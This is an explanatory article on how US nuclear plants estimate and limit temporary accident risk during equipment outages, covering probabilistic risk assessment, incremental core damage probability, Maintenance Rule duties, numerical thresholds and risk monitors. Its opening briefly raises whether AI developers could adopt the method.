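# Limits on temporary risk increases in nuclear plants, and whether AI deployments could use them

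## Why a nuclear plant's risk changes from day to day

Configuration risk management means estimating and limiting the extra accident risk at a nuclear power plant while some of its equipment is out of service. A reactor has backup pumps, valves and generators so that one breakdown does not cause an accident. While workers are servicing one of those backups, which can take hours or days, the estimated chance of an accident is higher. Operators in the United States calculate the increase, compare it with numerical limits and take precautions while it lasts. Developers of artificial intelligence also make changes that may raise risk for a while, such as updating a model already in use or giving it a new tool, but whether they could use the nuclear method depends on its details.

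The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's commercial reactors and oversaw 95 of them in 2026, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Every licence includes technical specifications, a document that lists the equipment that must work and the steps operators must take when some of it does not. Most of this equipment has a completion time, which is the deadline for returning it to service. These rules may change, as the NRC (2026) has spent a year rewriting its regulations under Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump directed the agency to cut bureaucracy and speed up nuclear deployment.

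### Core damage, and the equipment that prevents it

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products of fission continue to decay, so it needs cooling water for a long time afterwards. If the water supply fails, the fuel heats up and the metal tubes around it start to fail. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, define core damage as fuel damage severe enough that the radioactive material released from the fuel could significantly affect public health if it reached the environment.

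Core damage is less severe than a meltdown and can happen well before one. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the fuel began to melt about 40 minutes after it was first uncovered. Core damage also does not mean that anyone outside the plant has received a dose of radiation. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes two further barriers beyond the fuel tubes, a steel vessel nine inches to a foot thick and a containment building of reinforced concrete. Analysts count core damage because it is the point at which safety depends on those two barriers alone.

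Most of the systems that deliver cooling water run on electricity, so a plant needs reliable supplies of both water and power. Designers provide this through redundancy, installing two or more trains, each a complete set of pump, valves, controls and power supply that can do the job without the others. If each of two trains fails once in 50 attempts, and they fail independently, both fail together once in 2,500. That independence is a major assumption, because a flood in a shared room, a bad batch of fuel oil or one mistaken repair procedure can disable both trains at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

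### A small risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines the ways equipment and people can fail into an estimate of how often an accident would happen. Analysts start with three questions, in the NRC's wording: what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequence. The first comprehensive PRA of a nuclear plant was the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Designers had sized their safety systems for the rupture of a large pipe, but the study indicated that small breaks could contribute more to the overall risk.

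Analysts start by listing initiating events, the disturbances that could begin an accident, and estimating how often each occurs. For each event, they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A second diagram, the fault tree, breaks a system's failure down into failures of its parts. Each path through the event tree that ends in core damage is a sequence with its own frequency. A full PRA contains thousands of these sequences, and as the NRC explains, the frequency of core damage is the sum of their frequencies.

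A simple example is a plant with two emergency diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling systems alone. The initiating event is the loss of all outside electricity. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, estimate a US average of about 0.024 such events per reactor per year of operation, or one in roughly 42 years.

*System Study* (Ma, 2025) gives industry figures for backup generator failures in 2024. A generator has a chance of about 0.2 percent of failing to start, 0.3 percent of starting but failing as it takes up its load, and 0.09 percent of failing in each hour that it then has to run. Over a full day, these add up to about 2.6 percent. A pessimistic calculation would assume that outside power stays off for that day and that the fuel has no other protection.

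| State of the plant | What must fail once outside power is gone | Chance of that | Core damage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators available | Both generators | 0.026 × 0.026 ≈ 0.00068 | 0.024 × 0.00068 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year |
| One generator in pieces on the workshop floor | The other generator | 0.026 | 0.024 × 0.026 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year |

Removing one generator multiplies the estimated risk by about 38, because an accident then requires one failure after a loss of power instead of two. The remaining generator and the grid are as reliable as before.

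The factor of 38 is too high for a real plant, which has other protection, including pumps that run on steam. Crews also often restore outside power within the day. Johnson and Ma found that recovery took an average of 3.6 hours after grid failures, but more than 44 hours after severe weather. Two generators can also fail from a common cause, so having both protects the plant less than the multiplication suggests, and losing one raises the risk by a smaller factor. A complete PRA also includes pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and many other events, some of which have little to do with diesel generators, so the plant's total risk rises by a smaller factor than the risk from this one sequence.

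In Ma's models, plants that need one of two generators have about a 0.3 percent chance of losing emergency power during a 24-hour mission. The simple arithmetic gives about half that, even after allowing for the time generators spend in maintenance. The models include common causes, cooling equipment and switchgear, and they use older and somewhat worse failure data. For plants that need one of at least four power sources, the chance is about 0.04 percent. Extra trains clearly help, but much less than they would if failures were independent.

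### Frequencies, probabilities and the length of a job

The numbers in the last column of the table are frequencies, or rates per year. Siu and colleagues give the example of a plant that loses outside power at a rate of 0.05 per year. The intervals between losses would average 20 years, but any one interval could be far shorter or longer. At a rate of one in 10,000 years, the average interval is, in their words, "a theoretical concept", since no reactor will run that long. Analysts can still use the rate to calculate the probability of an event in a stated period.

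If events occur at random at a steady rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If blackouts occur at a rate of 0.05 per year, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 63 percent. When λ*t* is very small, as it is for core damage, the probability is about equal to the rate multiplied by the time.

A rate of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year is high for a reactor, but it lasts only as long as the generator overhaul. If the overhaul takes a week, the probability of core damage in that week is 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/365, or about 1 in 84,000. In an ordinary week in the same example, the probability is about 1 in 3 million. The week of maintenance therefore adds as much accident probability as 38 weeks with both machines ready.

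Temporary and permanent changes in risk are measured differently. If the owner sold the second generator, the core damage frequency would stay higher until the plant closed, so the natural measure would be the rise in annual frequency. A repair raises the frequency only temporarily, so the measure has to include how long the rise lasts. Analysts multiply the rise above the zero-maintenance baseline (the core damage frequency with all modelled equipment available) by its duration to get the incremental core damage probability.

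The two kinds are harder to tell apart when temporary changes recur. Ma reports that a typical emergency generator was out for testing or maintenance for about 1.4 percent of operating time in 2024, or some five days a year. In the example, if two generators are each out for that long at different times, those ten or eleven days contribute slightly more to the year's accident probability than all the other days combined. Regulators have to watch for this when they change a deadline. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011), a guide the agency has since replaced, distinguished one-time changes to a completion time, which cover one condition for a stated period, from permanent changes, which apply whenever the equipment goes out of service from then on.

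Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of total core damage frequency, covering hazards inside and outside the plant, for 61 US reactors running at power. The estimates ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, with a median of 5 × 10⁻⁵, or once in 20,000 years. Estimates for new designs were far lower, from 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year. If the older reactors' average, also 5 × 10⁻⁵, held for all 95 US reactors, the chance of core damage in at least one of them would be just under half a percent a year.

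These figures come from models. The accident record suggests a higher rate, near 3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, based on one US core damage accident (Three Mile Island) in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues reply that such a count treats all plants as alike and ignores improvements since 1979. Their objection is fair, but a single event is consistent with a very wide range of true rates.

### Why operators take equipment out at all

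Taking a generator out of service for maintenance raises a plant's risk above the baseline, but without maintenance the generator would eventually become unreliable. Filters clog, seals harden, and a standby generator can have a fault for months that nobody discovers until a test or an emergency. The NRC's Maintenance Rule (10 CFR 50.65) requires operators to balance preventing failures through maintenance against minimizing the time that equipment is unavailable.

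In the example, each generator has a 2.6 percent chance of failing when needed and spends 1.4 percent of its time in maintenance. If the operator halved the maintenance, a generator would be out of service half as often. But if less maintenance raised the chance of failure to about 3.1 percent, that increase would cancel the benefit, and any larger increase would leave the plant less safe than before. An operator with two diesel generators would need many years of starts and runs to detect an increase of half a percentage point.

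Operators in the United States do some maintenance while the reactor is off, but they also deliberately take equipment out of service while it is running, within the times that the technical specifications allow. Weglian (2026), in *Configuration Risk Management*, a tutorial from the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, credits this practice, together with the Maintenance Rule, with better equipment performance, fewer unplanned outages, shorter refuelling stops and more electricity to sell. Operators have an obvious commercial motive, but the practice also has some safety justification, because a reactor that is switched off still needs cooling and is not free of risk. Siu and colleagues describe a 1990 French study which found that under some conditions core damage was about as likely during shutdown as at full power.

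### What else changes the risk

Engineers call the state of a plant at a given time its configuration. It covers which equipment is available, how operators have lined it up, and the conditions outside. Planned maintenance is the most orderly way to change the configuration, but Weglian also lists routine tests, which can briefly keep a machine from responding to a real emergency, and breakdowns, which can happen no matter what else is already out of service.

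Weather also changes a plant's risk. Cold can freeze the small pipes that feed instruments, and storms can bring down power lines. Johnson and Ma found that severe weather caused 16 percent of US losses of outside power between 1987 and 2008 and 33 percent between 2009 and 2023, and that the events were not spread evenly across the months. Risk also depends on whether the reactor is running, since reactors lost outside power about four times as often per year of shutdown as per year of operation.

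The effect of each change depends on the others, so a job that was acceptable on Monday can be a poor idea on Thursday. In the example, a storm that doubles the chance of losing the grid adds 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year to the core damage frequency if both generators are ready, but 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ if one is dismantled. An operator who assessed each change separately would miss most of that increase.

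## How a temporary risk increase is measured

The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for judging mistakes in maintenance planning, gives an exact formula for the incremental core damage probability (ICDP) of a maintenance job:

ICDP = (core damage frequency in the configuration − zero-maintenance core damage frequency) × hours in the configuration ÷ 8,760

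A year has 8,760 hours, so the division turns the length of the job into a fraction of a year.

A hypothetical plant has a zero-maintenance baseline core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Taking one of its two diesel generators out of service for planned work raises this to 8 × 10⁻⁵. The increase is 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year, so a seven-day job has an ICDP of 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 168/8,760, or about 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. The ICDP reaches 1 × 10⁻⁶, the level at which US operators generally start taking extra precautions, after about 6.1 days. It excludes the risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ that the plant would have run that week with both generators available.

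To calculate 8 × 10⁻⁵, analysts mark the generator as unavailable in the PRA and solve the whole model again. They must also consider whether the work could start an accident, for instance if a technician opens the wrong breaker. Some operators' software does not adjust the frequency of initiating events, and the NRC lists this as a reason for its inspectors to ask for an independent calculation.

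### Several configurations in a row

A plant often passes through several configurations during one job. On a graph of core damage frequency against time, each configuration is a step, and the ICDP is the area between the steps and the baseline. In symbols:

ICDP = ∫ [CDF(*t*) − CDF₀] d*t*

Here CDF(*t*) is the core damage frequency at time *t*, CDF₀ is the zero-maintenance baseline, and time is in years. If the frequency is constant within each configuration, the integral is the sum of each increase multiplied by its duration. Weglian compares cumulative measures like this one to tanks that fill over time.

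Suppose the generator in the invented plant has been out of service for five days when a steam-driven pump fails. With both out, the core damage frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The crew finishes work on the generator on day seven as planned, and the pump returns to service at the same time.

| Period | Core damage frequency (per year) | Increase over baseline (per year) | ICDP added | Running total |
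|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 5, generator out | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Days 5 to 7, generator and pump out | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Before the pump failed, the ICDP grew by about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ a day. Afterwards it grew by 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ a day, eight times as fast, and it passed 1 × 10⁻⁶ a little over three hours after the failure. The last two days account for three quarters of the total.

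Adding the two periods together is an approximation. If *p* and *q* are the probabilities of an accident in each period, the probability of at least one accident is *p* + *q* − *pq*, because simple addition double-counts the case in which accidents happen in both. Here *pq* is about 2 × 10⁻¹², a millionth of the total, so analysts can ignore it. The error would matter only for much larger risks. Even an area of 0.1 is only about 5 percent higher than the true probability, 0.095.

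The ICDP does not depend on how the risk was spread over time. In the invented plant, 18 hours with both the generator and the pump out have the same ICDP as six days with only the generator out. If the model is right, the two are equally likely to end in core damage. But the plant has much less protection left during the 18 hours, so an error in the model of that remaining protection would matter more.

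Weglian also describes a simpler measure, the ratio of the current frequency to the baseline, which is 4 with the generator out and 25 with both out. The ratio does not account for how long the increase lasts, and it can go up when a plant becomes safer. If better fire protection removed 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year from the risk in every configuration, the ratio for the generator job would rise from 4 to 7, but the ICDP would stay the same.

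### Why two outages can add more risk than their sum

Increases add up over time, but the increase from having two pieces of equipment out at once is often not the sum of their separate increases. Suppose that losing only the pump would raise the invented plant's core damage frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, an increase of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The separate increases for the generator and the pump would then total 9 × 10⁻⁵, but the increase with both out is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than five times as much.

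The extra risk comes from accidents that require both the first generator and the pump to fail. Analysts list the ways to reach core damage as minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of failures that together damage the core, but would not if any one of them had not happened. In the invented plant, one cut set consists of a long loss of outside power and the failure of the second generator, the first generator and the pump. Suppose that the power loss and the second generator's failure happen together at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, and that the first generator has a 2.6 percent chance of failing when needed and the pump a 5 percent chance.

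| Out of service | Frequency of this cut set (per year) | Whole plant (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.026 × 0.05 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pump | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.026 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| First generator | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

This cut set makes up less than 3 percent of the baseline frequency, but 84 percent of the frequency when the generator and the pump are both out. If the two machines had no cut set in common, the increase with both out would be the sum of their separate increases.

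A PRA has so many cut sets that analysts normally discard those below a chosen frequency. This can cause errors in the software when components are out of service, because a cut set that was negligible with everything working can dominate the risk once two of its components are gone, and it may already have been discarded. In its 2011 guide to changing technical specifications, the NRC advised analysts to lower the cut-off further for combinations of outages than for single outages, and to take particular care when reusing a list of cut sets from an earlier calculation.

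Overlaps also become more likely if the regulator allows longer outages, because a random failure has more time to coincide with planned work. The NRC noted that such overlaps have little effect on a plant's average risk, although the risk can be large while they last. An operator who looked only at the yearly average could miss them.

### When the generator has broken down

In the example so far, the generator is out for planned work. If it had broken down instead, the same equipment would be missing, but the risk would be higher because its twin may have the same defect. There is much less reason to suspect the twin if the first generator was working when the crew took it apart.

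The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's analysts, gives the example of a plant with three diesel generators, any one of which can supply the emergency power it needs. Each generator has about a 2.7 percent chance of failing during its run. In about 1.1 percent of failure events, a common cause disables two generators, and in about 0.35 percent it disables all three. The handbook uses these figures to calculate the chance that the plant loses all emergency power at least partly from a common cause.

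| State of the three generators | Chance of losing all emergency power through a common cause |
|---|---|
| All available | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One out for planned maintenance | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| One has failed | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

Planned maintenance on one machine more than doubles the chance that all three are unavailable, because a common cause then has to disable only the other two. A breakdown of one machine multiplies the chance by 37, to 3.9 × 10⁻³. The analysts already know that one machine has failed, so the chance depends mainly on how often such failures also affect the others. Most of the 3.9 × 10⁻³ comes from the 0.35 percent of failure events that affect all three machines.

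The two remaining generators can also both fail independently, with a chance of about 7 × 10⁻⁴. With this included, the chance of losing all emergency power is about 9 × 10⁻⁴ during planned work and 4.6 × 10⁻³ after a breakdown, nearly five times as high.

Suppose that 2 percent of generator breakdowns in the invented plant have a cause that also disables the other generator. After one generator breaks down, the other's chance of failing would be about 4.6 percent instead of 2.6 percent. If the risk increase from losing one generator comes entirely from accidents in which the other also fails, that increase would grow from 6 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The outage would then reach an ICDP of 1 × 10⁻⁶ after about three and a half days instead of six.

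The crew may not know at first why the machine failed. The NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2026), a procedure for inspectors, covers this case at plants that calculate their own completion times. If the operator cannot establish with high confidence, before the ordinary completion time runs out, that the remaining equipment is free of the defect, the NRC accepts two treatments:

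- The operator includes the higher chance of a common-cause failure in the calculation, which shortens the time available for the repair.
- The operator takes additional risk management actions, beyond any that the calculation already takes into account.

The second treatment may well reduce the risk, but nobody has to show by how much. The NRC says the benefits of some of these actions are generally not quantifiable. Two plants could therefore report the same ICDP even though one has a suspect generator and precautions of unknown value.

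For planned work, the NRC's 2011 guide let analysts set the common-cause term to zero if the twin machine had just passed a test and the job was short compared with the time between tests. The agency is stricter after a breakdown, at least when it judges the event in hindsight. It then follows a principle from its earlier report *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, under which a successful test of the twin does not lower the estimate. Common-cause failures are rare even after one machine has failed, so the twin will nearly always pass. If analysts lowered the estimate whenever it passed, they would never count the small chance that the defect could have spread.

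That argument works for judging how serious a past event was, but for deciding what to do over the next few days, a passed test does count as evidence about the twin generator. It is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a test of an hour or two cannot rule out a fault that would stop the generator after twenty hours.

### Which baseline to subtract

A PRA can also produce an average-maintenance figure for a plant's normal risk. It is higher than the zero-maintenance figure because it includes the share of the year that each machine usually spends out of service. The NRC's 2026 manual uses "baseline" for the average-maintenance figure, while Weglian uses it for the zero-maintenance figure.

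The average is the right figure for a plant's risk over a whole year, but subtracting it when measuring a single outage understates the added risk, because the average already includes some of the risk from outages of that kind. Suppose the invented plant's average-maintenance frequency is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year. If the operator subtracted that from 8 × 10⁻⁵, the seven-day generator job would appear to have an ICDP of 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1.15 × 10⁻⁶, and the crew would seem to have half a day longer before reaching 1 × 10⁻⁶.

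That error is about 8 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a PRA, but it is proportionally larger for minor outages. A job that raised the frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ would appear to make the plant safer than normal, and an operator who did many such jobs would record no increase.

At plants that calculate their own completion times, the NRC asks inspectors to read through the cut sets for the baseline and for the altered plant. Neither list should contain entries for equipment that is out for testing or maintenance, since the risk increases would otherwise be "artificially lowered".

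### The measure for changing a deadline

An operator who wants a longer completion time has to estimate the risk of outages that have not happened yet. For this the NRC's 2011 guide defined the incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP). The NRC issued a revised guide in 2021. The 2011 definition is:

ICCDP = (core damage frequency with the equipment out and average unavailability for everything else − core damage frequency with average unavailability) × the full completion time

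"Conditional" means that the calculation assumes the equipment is out of service, however rarely that happens. The formula differs from the ICDP formula in two ways.

First, it uses average maintenance on both sides of the subtraction. When an operator calculates an ICDP, the state of the plant is known or planned. A new completion time will apply to outages years ahead, when nobody can say what else will be out of service, so the analysts use averages. Subtracting an average from a specific configuration hides part of the increase. Using averages on both sides has a less simple effect, because it raises both figures and the difference may come out slightly higher or lower than with zero maintenance.

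Second, the ICCDP uses the full time the rule would allow. If the owner of the invented plant asked for 14 days to repair a generator, the ICCDP would be roughly 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, even if most repairs took four days. The actual ICDP of a four-day repair would be about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷.

The NRC advised against adding up the ICCDPs of different completion times, because each measures the added risk from a single event, assuming that event happens. If two machines can be out of service at once, analysts have to evaluate that configuration separately. A yearly total requires a different calculation that includes how often each outage occurs.

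### Large early releases

Core damage frequency does not reflect the condition of the containment building, so operators also estimate the frequency of a large early release, meaning a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. Using this frequency in place of core damage frequency in the same formulas gives the incremental large early release probability (ILERP), the counterpart of ICDP, and the incremental conditional large early release probability (ICLERP), the counterpart of ICCDP. The limits are usually a tenth of those for core damage.

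Some faults raise only these measures. Suppose the invented plant has a large early release frequency of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year, and a valve that should seal the containment sticks open. Core damage becomes no more likely, so the ICDP is zero. But if the frequency of a large early release rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, a week with the faulty valve has an ILERP of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. This is above the 1 × 10⁻⁷ that corresponds to an ICDP of 1 × 10⁻⁶.

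Operators can calculate these figures only if their PRA models how the containment behaves after core damage. The NRC expects operators to consider the containment before maintenance, but no regulation requires such a model, and they can use a written judgement instead of a number.

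## The duty to assess and manage risk before maintenance

US operators calculate these risk increases largely because of paragraph (a)(4) of the Maintenance Rule. Before any maintenance, including tests and repairs, operators must "assess and manage the increase in risk that may result from" the work. The paragraph sets no numerical limit on the increase, and it lets operators limit the assessment to equipment that is significant to public health and safety.

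The NRC's 2026 manual on maintenance mistakes says that paragraph (a)(4) of the rule "neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages" taking on risk through maintenance. The owner of the invented plant may dismantle a generator and quadruple the core damage frequency, as long as staff assess the increase first and take suitable precautions. The technical specifications set the firm deadline for returning the generator to service.

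### From a recommendation to a duty

The NRC published the Maintenance Rule in 1991, and operators had to comply from July 1996. At first, the rule only recommended a risk assessment before maintenance. The NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a draft guide to the rule, describes how that changed. By July 1998, inspectors had checked every US plant site and found that all the operators had programmes for these assessments. But some programmes had weaknesses that could lead to poor assessments, and staff had sometimes skipped the assessment, even for some work that significantly raised the risk.

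Partly because of these findings, the NRC added paragraph (a)(4) in July 1999 to stop operators from inadvertently putting a plant into a high-risk condition. The inspections had shown that under a recommendation alone, every operator created a programme but staff did not always use it. The NRC published guidance in May 2000 and in June set the date for the new duty to take effect.

Operators can follow NUMARC 93-01, a guideline that the industry wrote and the NRC endorsed. It is named after the industry council that first issued it, and its section 11 covers paragraph (a)(4). Revision 4D is the *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC (2018) endorsed the current edition, revision 4F. The main change concerned which emergency equipment falls under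 the Maintenance Rule, and the NRC's 2026 manual gives the same risk limits for 4F as the 2015 edition.

An operator may use a different method if it satisfies the rule. Most of the detail is in each plant's procedures, and NRC inspectors check what staff do against them.

### What the assessment covers

The Nuclear Energy Institute advises operators to include in the assessment all equipment covered by the plant's PRA for internal events, such as pipe breaks and equipment failures, and any other equipment they have classed as highly important to safety. They may leave out equipment in the PRA if it has little effect on safety in every configuration. They must still include equipment that has little effect only when everything else is working, because it may become important when other equipment is out of service.

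While the reactor is running, the assessment also covers fires and floods that start inside the plant. Staff need to consider weather and external flooding only if such conditions are imminent or likely during the work. Earthquakes come without warning, so operators can in practice leave them out. The calculated risk of a job may therefore be too low if the equipment out of service is needed mainly after an earthquake.

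Many plants cannot calculate fire risk in the same model as other risks. The guideline offers them a simple scheme based on whether the plant would still have a way to prevent core damage after a fire. If it would, normal controls are enough for up to 30 days. If it would not, staff should take precautions after three days and avoid exceeding 30 days. The institute warns against using this scheme to combine fire risk with the risk from internal events, so a job could fall just below the threshold for each without anyone adding the two risks.

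Jobs that take only one piece of equipment out of service get a larger allowance. The institute believes the technical specifications cover these jobs adequately, so for the planned length of the job staff need only check for unusual outside conditions, such as severe weather or an unstable grid. The invented plant's seven-day generator job is just above the level for extra precautions, but if the technical specifications allowed seven days, an operator who relied on this allowance would not need to calculate the job's ICDP.

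Staff also have to consider the side effects of the work. Scaffolding, temporary lead shielding or an open flood barrier can affect equipment that nobody is repairing. If such an alteration will last more than 90 days while the reactor is running, the operator must also screen it under 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation that determines when a change to a plant needs the NRC's approval.

### Calculation and judgement

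Operators can assess a job's risk using numbers, structured judgement or both. For a numerical assessment, staff run the PRA for the planned configuration or look it up in a table of precalculated results.

For a qualitative assessment, they start with the functions that keep the plant safe: stopping the chain reaction, removing heat from the reactor, keeping enough water in it and keeping the containment sealed. For each function the work affects, they consider which systems could still perform it, how reliable those systems are, how likely it is that an event will require them, and how long the work will last.

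Staff using judgement can consider facts that the PRA leaves out, such as recent trouble with the generator that remains in service, but they can miss how risks combine. In the invented plant, losing the generator and the steam-driven pump together increases risk by more than five times the sum of their separate increases. Someone who checked the power supply and the cooling pumps separately might find each acceptable. The institute tells staff to look for dependencies between systems, but they would need a calculation to see how large the effect is.

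### When something else breaks

An assessment goes out of date if another machine fails during the work or a storm approaches. The institute advises staff to reassess the risk as quickly as the seriousness of the new condition warrants, without delaying repairs or precautions. If the crew restores the equipment first, nobody has to redo the assessment. The NRC instructs its inspectors to check that the operator reassesses promptly and, as far as practicable, before changing the configuration again.

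If the steam-driven pump fails five days into the generator job, as in the earlier example, staff have about seven days before the ICDP passes 1 × 10⁻⁵, the guideline's upper limit for planned work. They can use that time to suspend other jobs and return equipment to service.

Repairing equipment before calculating the risk makes sense because every hour it is out of service adds risk. However, the plant may then have no recorded risk estimate for a brief but dangerous combination of failures.

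### The numerical limits

For operators who calculate the risk, section 11 gives the following limits for a planned configuration. The second column gives the limits for a large early release.

| ICDP | ILERP | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Use normal work controls |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Consider factors that the numbers leave out, and take risk management actions |
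| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Normally, do not enter the configuration voluntarily |

At a reactor with the median US core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per year, an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ equals the probability of core damage in about one week of ordinary operation, and an ICDP of 10⁻⁵ equals the probability in about ten weeks.

The limit of 10⁻⁵ applies to configurations a plant chooses to enter, so an equipment failure can push a plant past it without anyone violating the guideline. According to the NRC, some plants' procedures prohibit planned configurations that exceed the limit, while others allow them under strict conditions, typically including the plant manager's written permission.

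The guideline has a separate ceiling for the core damage frequency itself. Operators should think carefully before voluntarily entering any configuration above 10⁻³ per year. If they do, they should stay only for a very short time and understand in detail which events are causing the risk.

This ceiling covers short jobs that the ICDP limits would miss. A job that raised the core damage frequency by 10⁻² per year would take about 53 minutes to reach an ICDP of 10⁻⁶, so if it lasted only 45 minutes, it would need only normal controls under the ICDP limits, even though the plant would have very little protection left. The invented plant is at half the ceiling with both the generator and the pump out.

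The Nuclear Energy Institute credits the bands and the ceiling to the Electric Power Research Institute's earlier *PSA Applications Guide*. (PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.) The bands entered section 11 when the industry revised it for the new rule, and the NRC endorsed that revision in May 2000. Section 11 does not derive the figures from a public health goal or explain why the first limit is 10⁻⁶ instead of, say, 3 × 10⁻⁶. The round powers of ten suggest the limits reflect judgement more than precise calculation.

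The institute calls the figures "one acceptable alternative". Because plants differ in baseline risk and containment, it leaves each operator to choose suitable thresholds. An operator may, for example, limit the rise in core damage frequency, either to an absolute amount or relative to the baseline.

### Risk management actions

The simplest precaution is to schedule jobs so that they do not overlap. Suppose the invented plant needs two days of work on the generator and two days on the steam-driven pump. If crews did both jobs at once, the ICDP would be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. If they did one after the other, the total would be about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, less than a fifth as much, and neither job would reach the level at which extra precautions apply.

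If the risk is still high after scheduling, the operator takes further risk management actions. The institute divides them into four kinds:

- Making staff more aware of the risk. The operators on shift discuss and approve the job, supervisors brief the maintenance crew, and the engineer responsible for the system attends.
- Shortening the job. Crews lay out parts in advance, practise on a mock-up, work around the clock or prepare a plan for restoring the equipment quickly.
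- Reducing the risk while the job lasts. Managers postpone work in the switchyard that might cut off outside power, keep other crews away from the remaining generator or arrange a backup for the missing equipment.
- Setting a final threshold, so that staff do not normally choose to enter the riskiest configurations.

Operators can calculate the benefit of a shorter job from the ICDP formula, but the benefit of a briefing is much harder to estimate.

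When the NRC judges past mistakes, it divides the estimated risk by about three (half an order of magnitude) if the operator effectively carried out one or two of the four kinds of action, and by ten for three or more. The NRC adopted this rule of thumb to avoid lengthy calculations, so it is not good evidence that the actions reduce risk by those amounts. Their real effect probably varies a great deal, since a backup generator could replace most of the lost protection, while a briefing might change nothing.

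Inspectors check that plants take the actions. The NRC requires them to examine at least ten samples of risk assessment and management each year at a typical site with one reactor. They walk through the plant to look for new hazards, such as a blocked sprinkler or an open fire barrier, and confirm that the precautions remain in place for as long as the procedures require.

### Risk monitors and their colours

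Staff often need a risk estimate within minutes, so many plants use a risk monitor, software that recalculates the risk whenever the configuration changes. Weglian explains that analysts first link each piece of equipment to the matching failures in the PRA, and the software then updates the model when staff record that a pump is out of service. During a storm, for example, it can also raise the assumed frequency of events such as the loss of outside power.

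Planners can run next week's schedule through the monitor and separate jobs that would be risky together. The monitor can also rank out-of-service equipment by how much the risk would fall if it were restored, and working equipment by how much the risk would rise if it failed. Staff can use these rankings to decide what to repair first and what to protect.

Most people at a plant do not need to interpret core damage frequencies, because operators usually translate the results into four colours:

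- Green means normal work controls.
- Yellow means that staff pay closer attention to risk and take some risk management actions.
- Orange means that they take more of these actions.
- Red is a state that the operator never enters voluntarily. If the plant reaches it anyway, staff control the risk closely until they can reduce it or shut the reactor down.

According to Weglian, typical thresholds are an ICDP of 10⁻⁶ for yellow, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for orange and 10⁻⁵ for red. The yellow and red thresholds match the guideline's limits, and the orange threshold splits the band between them.

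### Momentary and accumulated risk

Some operators set the colours by momentary risk, which is the core damage frequency in the current configuration, regardless of how long that configuration lasts. Weglian gives example thresholds of 2, 10 and 20 times the baseline for yellow, orange and red. ICDP thresholds are based on accumulated risk instead. The table compares the two methods for the invented plant, with accumulated risk starting from zero in each configuration.

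| Out of service | Momentary risk | Yellow by ICDP | Orange by ICDP | Red by ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 2.5 times baseline: yellow at once | After 12 days | After 61 days | After 122 days |
| Generator | 4 times baseline: yellow at once | After 6 days | After 30 days | After 61 days |
| Both | 25 times baseline: red at once | After 18 hours | After 3.8 days | After 7.6 days |

The momentary thresholds are much stricter here, which Weglian says is typical in the nuclear industry. Most US utilities are moving to accumulated thresholds, which give them more freedom to do short jobs. Accumulated thresholds also track the probability of an accident more closely, because they account for how long a job lasts.

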